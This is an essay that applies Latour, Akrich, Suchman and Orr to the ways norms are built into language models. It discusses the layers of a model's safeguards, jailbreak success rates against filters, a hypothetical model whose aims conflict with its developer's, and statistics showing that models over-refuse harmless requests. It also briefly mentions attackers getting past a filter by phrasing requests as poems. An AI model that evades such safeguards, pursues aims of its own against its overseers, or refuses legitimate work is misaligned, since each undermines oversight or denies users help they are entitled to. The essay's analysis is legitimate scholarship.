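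Anyone who oversees such a system therefore needs to know what it is trying to achieve, how many kinds of obstacle it can get around, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test, which was never a concern with larvae. Callon's vocabulary allows these questions, but a rule that describes currents and agents in the same terms gives an observer no reason to ask them. The biologists could design the collectors without asking such questions, but they needed to ask them about the fishermen, who got past the barrier around the young scallops once the catch was worth the trouble.

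## Norms built into artifacts and into language models

The mesh bags in St Brieuc Bay kept starfish off the young scallops without anyone standing guard. Designers shape people's conduct in much the same way, with speed bumps, turnstiles and childproof caps. Bruno Latour and Madeleine Akrich, his colleague at the École des Mines, developed a vocabulary to describe this, much of it in their chapters of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992).

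Latour starts with a note on a door in Paris one freezing February that read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". The groom was an automatic door-closer that had stopped working. People forget to close doors, so a building's managers can train every visitor, hire a porter or fit a spring. New visitors keep arriving, so the training never ends. With a porter, the managers have only one person to train, but the job is dull, and a porter who has been reliable for two months may still fail the next day. Fitting a spring is what Latour calls delegation, handing a task or a norm from people to an artifact. He suggests judging how much a device does by imagining the work people would have to do without it.

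People must in turn adapt to the device. A strong spring slams the door, so regular visitors learn to keep their distance and strangers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but whoever opens the door must supply the energy it stores, and Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not push hard enough to get in alone.

A script, in Akrich's sense, is the conduct that an object's design assumes of its users and pushes them toward. Her main example is a solar lighting kit that a French government agency wanted to supply to poorer countries. The designers worried that users would damage it, so they chose nonstandard plugs and sealed batteries. They kept the wires short because longer ones would have reduced the kit's performance. They also left out a separate switch, because someone might use it to get into the circuit. Akrich found that people in Africa could not fit the kit to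 their rooms or buy replacement lamps outside the capital, and often could not reach the only switch, which was on the lamp. The kit suited a docile user who never moved or repaired anything. Its designers had been trying to satisfy the agency and the governments that would receive the gift, neither of which would be using the kit.

A program of action is the conduct a designer wants, and an anti-program is whatever other people want or do that conflicts with it. An observer who starts from the other people's side would reverse the labels. In French Polynesia, solar kits had a regulator that cut the power when the battery ran low, to stop people from using too much. Tired of calls from users whenever the television went dark in the evening, the electrician wired a fuse around the regulator. The regulator still worked as its designers intended, but users could now restore the power themselves.

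### The weighted hotel key

In *Technology is Society Made Durable*, published in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), Latour argues that artifacts are "responsible for the durability of social forces". His example is a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk when they go out. The manager tries four versions of this program. Latour gives no figures, but each addition gets more guests to leave their keys, roughly as follows.

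| Version | What the manager does | Who now leaves the key | Who still takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hands out keys and hopes | Almost nobody | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Asks guests aloud | Attentive and obliging guests | Guests who forget or don't understand |
| 3 | Adds a written sign | Forgetful guests who read it on the way out | Guests who can't read the language or don't care |
| 4 | Adds a heavy metal weight | Almost everyone, to be rid of the thing | Guests acting in bad faith and very absent-minded professors |

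The weight on the key works so well because it doesn't depend on what guests understand. A sign is useless to someone who can't read it, but a heavy piece of metal is awkward in anyone's pocket. The weight also changes what guests are doing, from obeying a request to getting rid of an awkward object. The manager therefore gets the right behavior even from guests who may not share the manager's purpose.

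A guest might still break the ring that joins the key to the metal. The manager could then have the ring soldered, which Latour calls an anti-anti-program. A guard who searched everyone at the door would save every key but would drive the guests away. At some point the manager accepts losing a few keys and stops adding safeguards.

Latour then imagines that the manager relies on the weight alone, taking down the signs and no longer asking guests to return their keys. A few more guests comply than before, but the rest carry key and weight around the city, unaware of what the manager wants. In this account, compliance lasts only while the manager keeps up the requests, signs and weights together. This is a thought experiment, and in a real hotel a heavy enough weight might work without a sign. Even so, the example qualifies Latour's claim about durability more than his title suggests.

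### Low bridges on Long Island

Langdon Winner, the critic of Pinch and Bijker, gave a more disturbing example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). In his account, the planner Robert Moses chose low overpasses for Long Island's parkways to keep buses out. Many poor and black New Yorkers depended on buses, so the bridges helped keep the beaches white. If Winner was right, the bridges enforced segregation for decades without guards or any help from the drivers who passed under them.

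The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). The law already barred buses and trucks from parkways, on Long Island as elsewhere, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them off, and other roads led to the beaches. Winner had also taken his evidence for Moses's motive secondhand from a biography.

Joerges's reply seriously weakens the example. When a law and a bridge both exclude buses, nobody can tell from the absence of buses which one kept them out, just as nobody could separate the effect of pay from that of teamwork in the first coal-face comparison. But the wider claim still holds in a weaker form. If the state had lifted the ban, a bus too tall for the bridges would still have had to take another road until someone paid to rebuild them.

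A note to Akrich's chapter in Bijker and Law sets the bridges beside a case from Paris that fits this weaker claim better. At the end of the nineteenth century, the city's radical council chose metro tunnels too narrow for standard trains, to keep the private railway companies out whichever party later came to power. This worked for seventy years. Artifacts can make a norm last by making it expensive to reverse. A later council could have repealed a regulation at one meeting, but it would have had to dig to widen the tunnels.

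How much artifacts control conduct still depends on the conditions around them. Akrich points out that the bridges could sort people by race only because black families were less able to afford cars. If incomes had become equal, the same bridges would have stopped keeping them out. Brey (2005) distinguishes a realist view, in which artifacts have properties and agency of their own, from a constructivist one, in which people attribute these to them. A bridge's clearance fits the realist view well enough, since a bus that is too tall can't pass under it, whatever people believe about the bridge. But whether the bridge excludes the poor depends on the combination of the bridge, the buses, the law and people's wages.

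Joerges also owned another of Latour's examples, a Berlin house key with a bit at each end. After unlocking the door, a tenant can get the key back only by pushing it through to the other side and locking the door again. This is a clever way to deal with careless tenants, but a tenant can also turn the lock while the door is open, and the bolt then stops the door from closing.

### Five layers of a language model

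A language model's developer can delegate a norm at several points. An operator, a company that builds a product on someone else's model, can add its own norms.

| Layer | Who writes the norm | Whose conduct it shapes | How people can revise or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | The developer's staff, by deciding what the model learns from | The model's, by limiting its abilities, and so every user's | The developer retrains the model; others can train a downloaded copy further |
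| Raters' judgments | The developer writes guidelines and raters fill the gaps | The model's, including when it refuses | The developer collects new ratings and trains again |
| Written principles | The developer | The model's, in cases that no rater saw | The developer can edit the text quickly but must retrain for the full effect |
| Standing instructions | The operator, within the developer's rules | The model's towards the users of one product | The operator edits the text, with immediate effect |
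| Filters around the model | The developer, the operator or whoever hosts the model | Users', by blocking what they send or receive | Whoever runs the software can adjust or remove them |

*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists some of the many separate decisions the layers involve, including who the raters are, whether an AI replaces them, how to settle their disagreements and what the refusal policy contains. It also notes that different companies may control different inputs. A firm that sells a device with a language model inside may control the conversations used to adapt the model, while the developer controls the training method.

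A bank's customer might therefore get a refusal that came from any of the five layers. The raters may have preferred cautious answers, or the bank may have told the model to discuss only the bank's accounts. Villagers with the lighting kit could see that the plug was the wrong shape, but the customer sees the same polite sentence in either case and has no obvious person to complain to.

The layers also differ in what they restrict. Leaving material out of the training data limits what the model can do, while ratings and principles affect what it tends to do with the abilities it has. A filter does not change the model, so anyone who runs the model without the filter gets the same abilities and tendencies.

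### Leaving hacking out of the training

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried the first kind of delegation in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

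Moonshot had reason to look beyond refusals. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes had tested its previous model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking. K3 helped develop exploits and carry out attacks.

On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of the new model trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, while K3 had solved 33.3%. Leaving the material out thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only a small part of what the model had gained over its predecessor:

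(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

About five-sixths of the improvement remained, most likely because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes further training across hundreds of domains at once, with gains in all of them. The new model also started from K3, so it probably retained anything K3 had learned about hacking.

Omission has one advantage over a written rule, which is that nobody can talk a model into using knowledge it doesn't have. This matters more for open-weight models, because people who download one can remove the filters and write their own standing instructions. As Constantin notes, nobody can recall a model after others have downloaded it. An omission stays in every copy unless someone trains the missing ability back in, and how hard that is depends on how much related skill the model kept. Since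 81% of the tasks were already within reach, there was little left to restore.

The method is also blunt, like leaving the switch out of the lighting kit. A security engineer who wants to find the flaws in a hospital's network before an attacker does gets the same weakened model as the attacker. Moonshot could not have distinguished between the two by choosing training data. A rule that the model applies case by case might distinguish between them, but it introduces other errors.

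### Refusing harmless requests

A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program. A model that has learned to be careful about killing may refuse to help, applying a sensible norm to a case it wasn't meant to cover. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) measured this kind of over-refusal in 32 language models, using requests that sound harmful but aren't. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. This suggests that many developers had made their models more cautious in general without making them much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

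Those models are now old, and a few of the refusals may have been reasonable, because language models wrote the test requests and other language models judged them harmless. Still, the pattern is consistent with training that mostly moves a single threshold, where a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above the threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions. To reduce both errors, the developer has to make the score more accurate.

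Developers can build norms into AI systems to some extent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. On ordinary traffic, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points. That is a very good trade-off, though a service with 100 million requests a day would still refuse about 380,000 more of them, most probably from people who meant no harm.

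### A device that reads

When the hotel manager moved the norm from a sign to a metal weight, it no longer mattered how each guest interpreted the words. Training also turns an AI developer's written principles into another form, billions of numbers, but the resulting model still has to interpret what people tell it, unlike a door-closer, which pushes with the same force whatever a visitor says. For example, a model with a rule against helping people break into computers has to work out whether the rule covers a student whose homework is to break into a practice server, and its answer may depend on how the student describes the homework.

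A language model is closer to Latour's porter than to his door spring because it can take account of what people say. This ability lets a porter hold the door for someone carrying a sofa, but it also lets a plausible stranger talk the porter into admitting a thief, and a spring does neither. Developers who want sensible exceptions have to use a system that can also make foolish ones. Better judgment reduces these without ruling them out.

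The mistakes are also harder to find in a language model. A door-closer that is too stiff for a grandmother is too stiff every day, and a mechanic can measure the force and loosen it, whereas a model may answer a question one day and refuse it the next because the user chose a different verb.

This affects how much protection a developer gets from adding layers. The metal weight helped the manager because it worked on the guests whom the sign had missed. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90% of them. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful request in 100 gets through. If the same misleading stories get past both, the figure could be as high as one in ten. A filter that is itself a language model processes the same text, so its mistakes may well overlap with those of the model it guards. Restrictions that don't depend on interpreting text are more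 likely to add protection. The Utah acne system can prescribe only from a list of approved treatments, and nothing a patient says can add a drug to that list.

Latour's claim that artifacts make norms durable therefore needs some adjustment for language models. In the Paris metro, the width of the tunnel was the restriction, so the restriction lasted as long as the tunnel did. A model's file can stay the same for years while its behavior varies with its instructions, its tools and what people ask of it, so a norm built into the model may not last as long as the file.

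For models that run on a developer's own machines, the relation is almost the reverse of the one in Paris. The developer can change a standing instruction or a filter for every user overnight, faster than a hotel could replace its keys or a legislature could amend a law. A norm lasts in this case because the company still wants to enforce it. This is closer to Latour's second scenario, in which the metal weight led only a few more guests to return their keys once the manager had stopped asking, than to his claim about durability. With open-weight models, the developer gives up that control. The downloaded file may last indefinitely, but each person who runs it decides which of the outer norms to keep.

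A model could also have something like an anti-program of its own, if training gave it an aim that conflicts with its developer's. Hotels never faced this difficulty, and Latour's note about a groom on strike was funny because a spring has no demands. A model with such an aim would interpret its rules in light of it. Better wording would help only a little, because how the words are applied would still depend on the model. A developer who wants a norm to constrain the model as well as its users has to put part of it outside the model's control, for instance by limiting which accounts the model can open or by requiring a second person to approve a payment.

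## Plans, situated action and machines that follow instructions

Anyone who follows written instructions has to work out what the words mean in their particular situation. In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, studied how people do this when a machine supplies the instructions. Her 1985 report on the study, *Plans and Situated Actions*, was published in 1987 as a book, which became influential.

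Xerox had heard that customers found one of its photocopiers "too complicated", which puzzled the designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices. They were visibly confused, and so was she. Duguid explains in *On rereading* (2013) that the company hoped engineers could get around this confusion by building a machine that understood its users.

### The copier and its users

The engineers attached an "expert help system", a computer with a screen, to a large copier. It asked what the user wanted to copy and how, selected a plan for that job, and displayed it a few instructions at a time. It could register some of what the user did, such as closing a cover or selecting Start. After each change, the program checked the plan backwards from its last step until it reached one that the user still had to do, then displayed the instructions for that step.

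This often worked well. Two users who had to redo a job with their page still on the glass expected the Start button to come up next, and it did. The program had skipped the instructions for placing the page because it detected that the cover was closed. It kept no record of the users' earlier actions and could not sense whether a page was on the glass.

Suchman filmed first-time users of the system. She gave them tasks that had caused trouble in offices and then left them alone. Some worked in pairs, so they had to tell each other on camera what they thought was going on. She transcribed the films in four columns, two for the users and two for the machine. The table below condenses one case, in which two people wanted four copies of an unbound document several pages long.

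| What the machine could not register | What it registered | What it did | What the designer assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users put in only the first page, planning to copy one page at a time | Paper in the document feeder | Displayed the Start button | The whole document is in the feeder |
| One user asks, "So it made four of the first?" | Someone selected Start | Made four copies and displayed that the job was complete | The users have what they wanted |
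| The users swap the first page for the second | Someone emptied the feeder and filled it again | Displayed an instruction to remove the original | The users still have to clear away the finished job |

The copier would now do nothing until someone removed the second page, which the users had just put in on purpose. The instructions were to load every page at once, but the users seem not to have read that part. Anyone nearby who knew the copier and heard the question about the first page would have corrected them immediately.

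Suchman calls this kind of trouble a garden path. The users didn't notice their mistake because they treated the screen a little like another person. In conversation, moving on to the next point usually means the last one was fine, so the users took each new instruction as confirmation that they had done the previous step correctly.

Other users saw a mistake where there was none. One pair asked for five copies of a bound document and got a single copy. The copier was working properly and had to make an unbound master copy before it could make the five. The pair thought something had gone wrong and looked for a way to fix it while the screen displayed the next step in the procedure.

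### Two claims in one argument

Suchman used the term "situated action" for action that people work out in response to circumstances, with plans as one resource and not as its cause. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No plan fixes its own application. Someone has to connect its words to the objects and events in front of them.
2. People use plans as resources. They consult a plan to prepare for action and cite it afterwards to explain what they did, but they settle the details along the way.
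3. A machine that treats the plan as the cause of its users' actions will therefore misread them when they depart from it or understand it differently.

A shopping list illustrates the first two points. It specifies the intended result of the trip but leaves the shopper to find the aisles and choose between brands. Svein (2023), in *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, quotes Suchman's comparison from the 1987 book, that it would be absurd to claim that a map controlled a traveler's movements. The Tavistock principle of leaving designs unfinished is based on a similar point about what designers can foresee.

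Suchman also contrasts European navigators with those from Truk, in Micronesia. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A Trukese navigator starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars. He can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman claims that all action is essentially like this, however carefully people plan it.

The films are good evidence that this copier failed to track what its users were doing, but weaker evidence about human action in general, because everyone Suchman filmed was new to the machine. She chose beginners because their difficulties reveal work that experts do without noticing. But experts may also follow plans more closely than beginners can.

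The argument also doesn't show that a machine could never act as people do. Suchman traces the copier's problems to limits on what it could register, what it could infer from that, and how well it could construct a reply. Engineers might overcome all of these limits. In places she goes further and treats "severe constraints" on access to evidence as characteristic of machines in general. That is a claim about technology, and it could turn out to be false even if she is right about people.

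### Machines that improvise

Philip Agre and David Chapman took Suchman's account of action as a guide to building better machines. In a passage that Spector quotes in *Situated Activity*, they describe life as "a continual improvisation". Their program Pengi plays Pengo, a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can kick the blocks to crush the bees, and moving the blocks changes the maze.

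Pengi follows rules, such as running away when something is chasing the penguin, instead of planning a route. It identifies things by their role at that moment, so "the bee that is chasing me" may be one bee now and another a second later. When the chase ends, the rule for running away no longer applies and Pengi follows another.

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the approach that Suchman, Agre and Chapman were criticizing. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of AI and had spent decades explaining thought as the manipulation of symbols, by which he meant patterns that stand for something. They argued that Pengi also manipulates symbols, because "the bee that is chasing me" stands for a bee, just as "she" stands for a person even though the person changes from one conversation to the next.

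They also showed that a conventional program can respond to circumstances. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program works from a list of goals in memory and never checks the pegs. Another, also made of ordinary symbolic rules, checks them before every move. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the final peg and moves it there if it can. If other disks are in the way, it picks the largest of those and tries to move it to the spare peg, repeating this process until it finds a possible move. If someone rearranges the disks halfway through, the first program can't recover, but the second carries on.

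### What counts as a plan

Suchman had written that a canoeist may plan a route down rapids but will abandon the plan when it comes to the details, and rely on skill. Vera and Simon thought experienced canoeists would find this very odd, because a good plan includes a rough path and ways of getting back to it. It also reduces the number of emergencies in which the canoeist has to improvise. Suchman did allow that planning can put the canoeist in a good position to start from, so the two sides were closer on this point than they sounded.

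Part of the disagreement is about the word "plan". If a plan is a fixed list of actions, Suchman is clearly right that people don't just carry it out. Vera and Simon usually have in mind a strategy, a rule that chooses each action according to the situation at the time:

action = π(s),

where s is the information the agent has about its situation and π is the rule.

This is a better account of planning, but the copier also used a strategy in this sense. Its program checked the machine's state after every change and chose the next instruction accordingly. However, the state s contained little more than the job the users had selected, the positions of covers, and whether there was paper in the feeder. It did not include what the users said or were trying to do. Even a cleverer rule could not have distinguished a one-page document from the first page of a longer one if both produced the same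 signals.

Vera and Simon have a good answer to the claim that no plan determines how it is applied. They discuss a driver who follows the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". The rule doesn't define a road or specify what to do where the road forks, but the driver has other learned processes that pick out the road to follow. A written rule can't contain everything needed to apply it, but a person or machine that has learned to apply it can supply the rest.

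Vera and Simon's example of such a machine was Navlab, a robot vehicle that could drive a half-mile suburban route with three intersections at 8 to 10 miles an hour. It planned its route on a map, and in one version a neural network that had learned from a human driver did much of the steering. Vera and Simon counted the network as a symbol system too, but gave no argument for this.

The same issue of the journal *Cognitive Science* carried several replies, including one by Suchman. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, accused Vera and Simon of confusing the symbols that people use, such as words and maps, with structures in the brain. The title of Agre's reply, *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993), fits Vera and Simon's position, because they defined symbols so broadly that a nerve impulse could be one. With that definition, it is hard to imagine any intelligent machine that would be evidence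 against their view.

In the same issue, Donald Norman observed that defenders of an established method tend to discount "the powers or even the novelty" of a new one (quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*). Vera and Simon did conclude that situated action was not a new approach to cognition. But even on a narrower definition of symbols, their examples show that machines can combine plans with quick responses to change, so plans and situated action do not exclude each other.

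Suchman's second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), keeps the copier study and adds a discussion of how shared cultural ideas of people and machines take material form in technology. This addition makes the book's argument depend less on what the machines of any particular decade can do.

### Agents that work for hours

Today's AI agents are a much harder test of the claim about machines than Navlab was. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, describe agents that work on their own for minutes or hours at a time. Some can coordinate thousands of changes to software already in use, and others search the research literature and write detailed reports on it.

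Nobody could write a fixed plan for work this long and expect it to hold. Suppose a five-hour task requires a decision every five minutes, or 60 decisions in all, and that any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. To succeed half the time, an agent has to get each decision right with probability

0.5^(1/60) ≈ 0.989,

which allows about one uncorrected mistake in 87 decisions. A software agent keeps such mistakes rare by running its code and responding to the error messages. By any ordinary description, it is working out its actions in response to circumstances.

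Software is an especially favorable case, however, because most of what an agent needs to know, such as whether a test failed, arrives as text. Very little belongs in the first column of Suchman's table except what the people who ordered the work know but haven't written down. Success in software therefore shows that agents can infer a great deal from the evidence they have and respond well to it, but not how they do when the evidence is harder to get.

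### When part of the situation is hidden

A machine that does well in one setting may lack the evidence it needs in another. Navlab's builders had earlier made robots that found their own way around labs and classrooms. Vera and Simon report that these robots failed badly outdoors, and that the team had to rethink every part of the task. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the failure is better evidence of how much settings differ than of what machines can do today.

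Information can also arrive late. Phoenix, a program that Vera and Simon discuss, fought forest fires in a simulation of Yellowstone. Its bulldozers moved away from danger by reflex, while a slower planning process decided where they should go. If two bulldozers were due to meet and a change of wind forced one to move away, the plan failed. Phoenix could make a new plan, but only after a routine check showed where the bulldozer had gone.

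Models have more difficulty when they have to act on what they see. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a model not built specifically to control robots, but it would be a poor success rate for housework. The simulation also left out many of the surprises of a real kitchen.

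People have the same difficulty. Jill Larkin, whose work Vera and Simon describe, recorded 100 mistakes that people made while brewing coffee. In 70 of them, the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. Others happened because people didn't know how to put the equipment together. A glass pot would probably have prevented more of these mistakes than better reasoning would.

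### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

At Xerox, people followed the machine's instructions, but with AI agents, people usually give the instructions and have to decide how much to write down. Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals who were early users of AI to brief both a human colleague and an AI system on a long project.

They wrote briefs for colleagues that gave the goal and the reasons for it but left the method open, while their briefs for AI set out detailed steps, criteria and compulsory check-ins. One participant gave the AI everything in the colleague's brief and added a note asking for a report at least once a day. In the same note, the participant told the AI never to make assumptions, but also to be creative.

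The participants expected AI to follow an instruction literally and miss its purpose. They were trying to remove every ambiguity in advance, which is impossible according to Suchman's first premise. A longer brief can prevent particular mistakes, but the AI still has to interpret the added sentences.

However, the study covers what people believe, not what AI can do. Nobody tested the briefs on a model, so a model might have done just as well with the compass. Some of the extra length also had nothing to do with distrust. For example, one participant would not have given a person 5,000 files to read, but an AI can read them easily.

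A study by Julie Burke, which Suchman discussed 40 years earlier, may provide another part of the explanation. Instructors in the study explained how to assemble a toy water pump. Those who wrote or recorded their instructions, with no chance of feedback, tended to over-explain, while those who sat with the learner said very little at first, then watched and added more when it was needed. Whether the two people could respond to each other mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written.

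The participants in the newer study wrote both briefs. They would have expected a colleague to come back with questions, but they expected AI to begin at once and carry on. If these expectations shaped what they wrote, detailed briefs are partly a response to how AI products work, and they might get shorter if agents asked more questions. Petridis and colleagues similarly recommend rough drafts, trial runs and well-timed check-ins. The participants also wanted an AI that would question unclear goals before starting work.

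### The half that survives

Suchman's claim about human action has held up better than her claim about machines. People do have to work out what a plan means as they go, and Vera and Simon's reply doesn't show otherwise. But their criticism does call for more emphasis on how plans often shape action while it is happening, because a sensible plan already includes what to do if things go wrong.

The general claim that machines can't do the same is no longer credible. Agents that can work on software for hours without help are good at inference and at adjusting their actions, which were two of the copier's weaknesses. Their remaining weakness is limited access to the situation. How much access they have varies by use, and better cameras or a habit of asking questions can improve it. A new employee who has never met the customers may misread a brief for the same reason an AI would.

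The surviving half also applies to the documents that developers write to guide their models. A constitution or specification can't determine how it will be applied any more than a copier's instructions could. Training supplies much of what is missing by teaching the model to apply the words. The property view of alignment is right that a developer can produce this ability and test it before release. But the information a model has about its situation depends on the people who later connect it to files, cameras and colleagues. An agent told to clear out unused files may sensibly delete a folder that nobody has opened for a year, because the only person who knows why it matters is on leave and never wrote the reason down.

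## Maintenance, repair and the work that keeps systems running

After an agent deletes a folder that turns out to matter, somebody has to find a backup, ask the absent colleague what the folder was for and warn the agent's other users. Anselm Strauss, a sociologist who had studied how hospital staff fit their work together, called this kind of effort "articulation work". "Articulation" here means joining, as in the joints of a skeleton. In a 1985 article, reprinted in *Creating Sociological Awareness*, he pointed out that tasks don't automatically fit together or fit the people doing them, so someone has to do that fitting in addition to the other work.

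Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, distinguished articulation work from a wider process that includes finding money, dividing up the labor and persuading or even coercing people to take part. Coordinators do articulation work officially, while secretaries on research projects do a great deal of it without the title. One part of the wider process is "interactional alignment", in which workers fit their actions to one another's. This is a process view of alignment, though it concerns people's alignment with one another. Strauss borrowed an example from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who had studied an AI research group. Its members would take a problem away and work on it alone, and the results could then be hard to fit back into the main project.

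In *Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace* (1986), Elihu Gerson and Star explained why such work never ends. They argued that every real system is open to a world its designers don't control. Nobody can list in advance everything that might come up during a task, so no formal description of a system is complete. Events may also contradict the description. People then settle on a compromise that gets the job done for the time being, and they need a new one when something else unexpected happens.

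The argument is sound, but it establishes only that there will always be some adjusting to do, not how much. A good description of a parking meter, for example, might cover everything that happens to the meter in a year. The argument also doesn't establish who or what does the adjusting.

### What the copier manuals left out

In *Talking About Machines* (1996), Julian Orr, a colleague of Suchman's at Xerox, described the work of the technicians who repaired the company's copiers in customers' offices. Geiger (2008), in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, writes that Orr concluded the technicians were maintaining a three-way relationship between themselves, their customers and the machines. About half of the problems came from misuse, and the technicians had a saying, "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer."

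That saying comes from *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, an account of Orr's work by the writer Stewart Brand. Brand describes Xerox's manuals as decision trees that told technicians what to do next without explaining why. The manuals contained nothing that technicians had learned in the field. Technicians shared that knowledge over meals, through what Orr called war stories.

In one such story, Xerox had fitted a copier with a new circuit board that no longer burned out when a part called a dicorotron short-circuited. Instead, the copier shut down and displayed an error code for a blown circuit breaker. The manual's remedy for that code was to replace various components, but not the dicorotrons. Two technicians spent four hours on the problem. They made the machine fail repeatedly until a second code appeared, and the manual's entry for that code led straight to the bad part. The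 new board had created a fault that the manual didn't cover, and the only way to pass on the solution was to tell people.

The technicians did value the schematic diagrams, which showed how the copier's systems were connected, because they could use them to reason about faults that nobody had listed. Anthropic relies on the same idea when it explains its reasons to Claude instead of only giving it rules.

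In 1991, Xerox researchers showed technicians an AI system for diagnosing faults. The technicians found it ingenious but of little use, because it covered only common faults that they already knew how to fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and checked themselves. In an early trial in France, they trained 40 technicians to use it and compared them with 40 similar colleagues. After two months, the Eureka group had about 10% lower parts costs and service times, with no significant difference on other measures. The trial was small and short, and its designers wanted it to succeed. But after Xerox France gave Eureka to all 1,300 of its technicians, its performance rose from average or worse to 5 to 20% better than the European average. This suggests that the technicians' manuals had probably been leaving out knowledge worth a good deal of money.

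### Why repair goes unseen

In *Rethinking Repair*, Jackson (2014) asks what researchers would notice if they started from breakdown and decay instead of invention. One of his examples is the beaches of Bangladesh, where workers take apart huge cargo ships with little more than blowtorches. By some estimates, 80% of the world's commercial ships end up there or in neighboring India, but histories of great ships rarely cover this stage. Jackson counts repair as a form of articulation work. He also criticizes the social construction of technology for focusing on the early period when a design stabilizes. On his account, closure settles less than Pinch and Bijker suggested, because people have to keep restoring what they have agreed on.

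Jackson also suggests that people who fix things may know things that designers and users don't, as Orr's technicians did. But designers can make repair harder. In 2012, a reviewer called Apple's new MacBook Pro the least repairable laptop his company had ever taken apart, because Apple had glued in the battery and soldered in the memory. That July, Apple withdrew 39 products from a green rating system that required easy disassembly, then reversed the decision within days, after customers and public buyers objected. This example partly supports the property view, since an inspector can check before sale how easy a laptop is to repair.

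Whether people notice repair work depends on the indicators they use to judge work, such as a finished object or straining muscles. "No work is inherently either visible or invisible," Star and Strauss (1999) wrote in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*. According to Talking About Organizations' summary of their cases, people sometimes see the product but not the worker, as when employers notice the clean house but not the cleaner. Sometimes they see the worker but not the work, as when a nurse's constant small adjustments go unnoticed as part of the background, and sometimes they see neither.

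Data workers, who label and rate training data, are often in the cleaner's position. In January 2023, *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya had labeled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a filter that OpenAI was building. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. ChatGPT's users benefited from the filter without seeing the workers who helped build it.

Making work visible can also harm the people who do it. When a Xerox district in Colorado gave technicians two-way radios, the technicians insisted that managers not listen in. Brand reports that the radios helped with diagnosis, training and morale, but headquarters wanted savings in dollars. It decided it could employ fewer technicians because they were more efficient, and it reduced the radios' range to save money.

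### The upkeep of a model

Keeping a language model aligned after release involves several kinds of maintenance. Managers can easily count some part of each kind, but those counts are incomplete.

| Task | What people are repairing | What is easy to count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers | An outdated estimate of what users want | Ratings per hour | Whether the rater understood the question |
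| Testing by attack | Safeguards that new tricks can get past | Successful attacks found | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Handling incidents | The effects of a failure in use | Hours until staff close a case | Harm that nobody reported |
| Updating filters | Filters that miss new wording or block harmless requests | Known attacks blocked | Users who gave up after a mistaken refusal |
| Writing new guidance | Rules that didn't foresee a case | Rules added | Whether the model applies them sensibly |

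Most of the articulation work lies between these tasks. Suppose attackers get past a filter by phrasing their requests as poems. The filter team trains the filter on such poems, and a week later teachers complain that it blocks poetry about war. Somebody has to connect the complaint with the change, persuade the filter team to revisit the change, and tell the raters how to judge violent poems. As with the copier's new circuit board, fixing one fault has created another, and the people who discover the new fault may not know the people who can fix it.

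### Keeping up with twice the code

Software companies log every change to their code, so they are a good place to measure whether human maintenance keeps pace with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output in June 2025. Output meant pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The output measurements cover the 564 developers active for at least three months.

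| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues estimate that a developer's own adoption and use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase in output reached all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it was due to AI.

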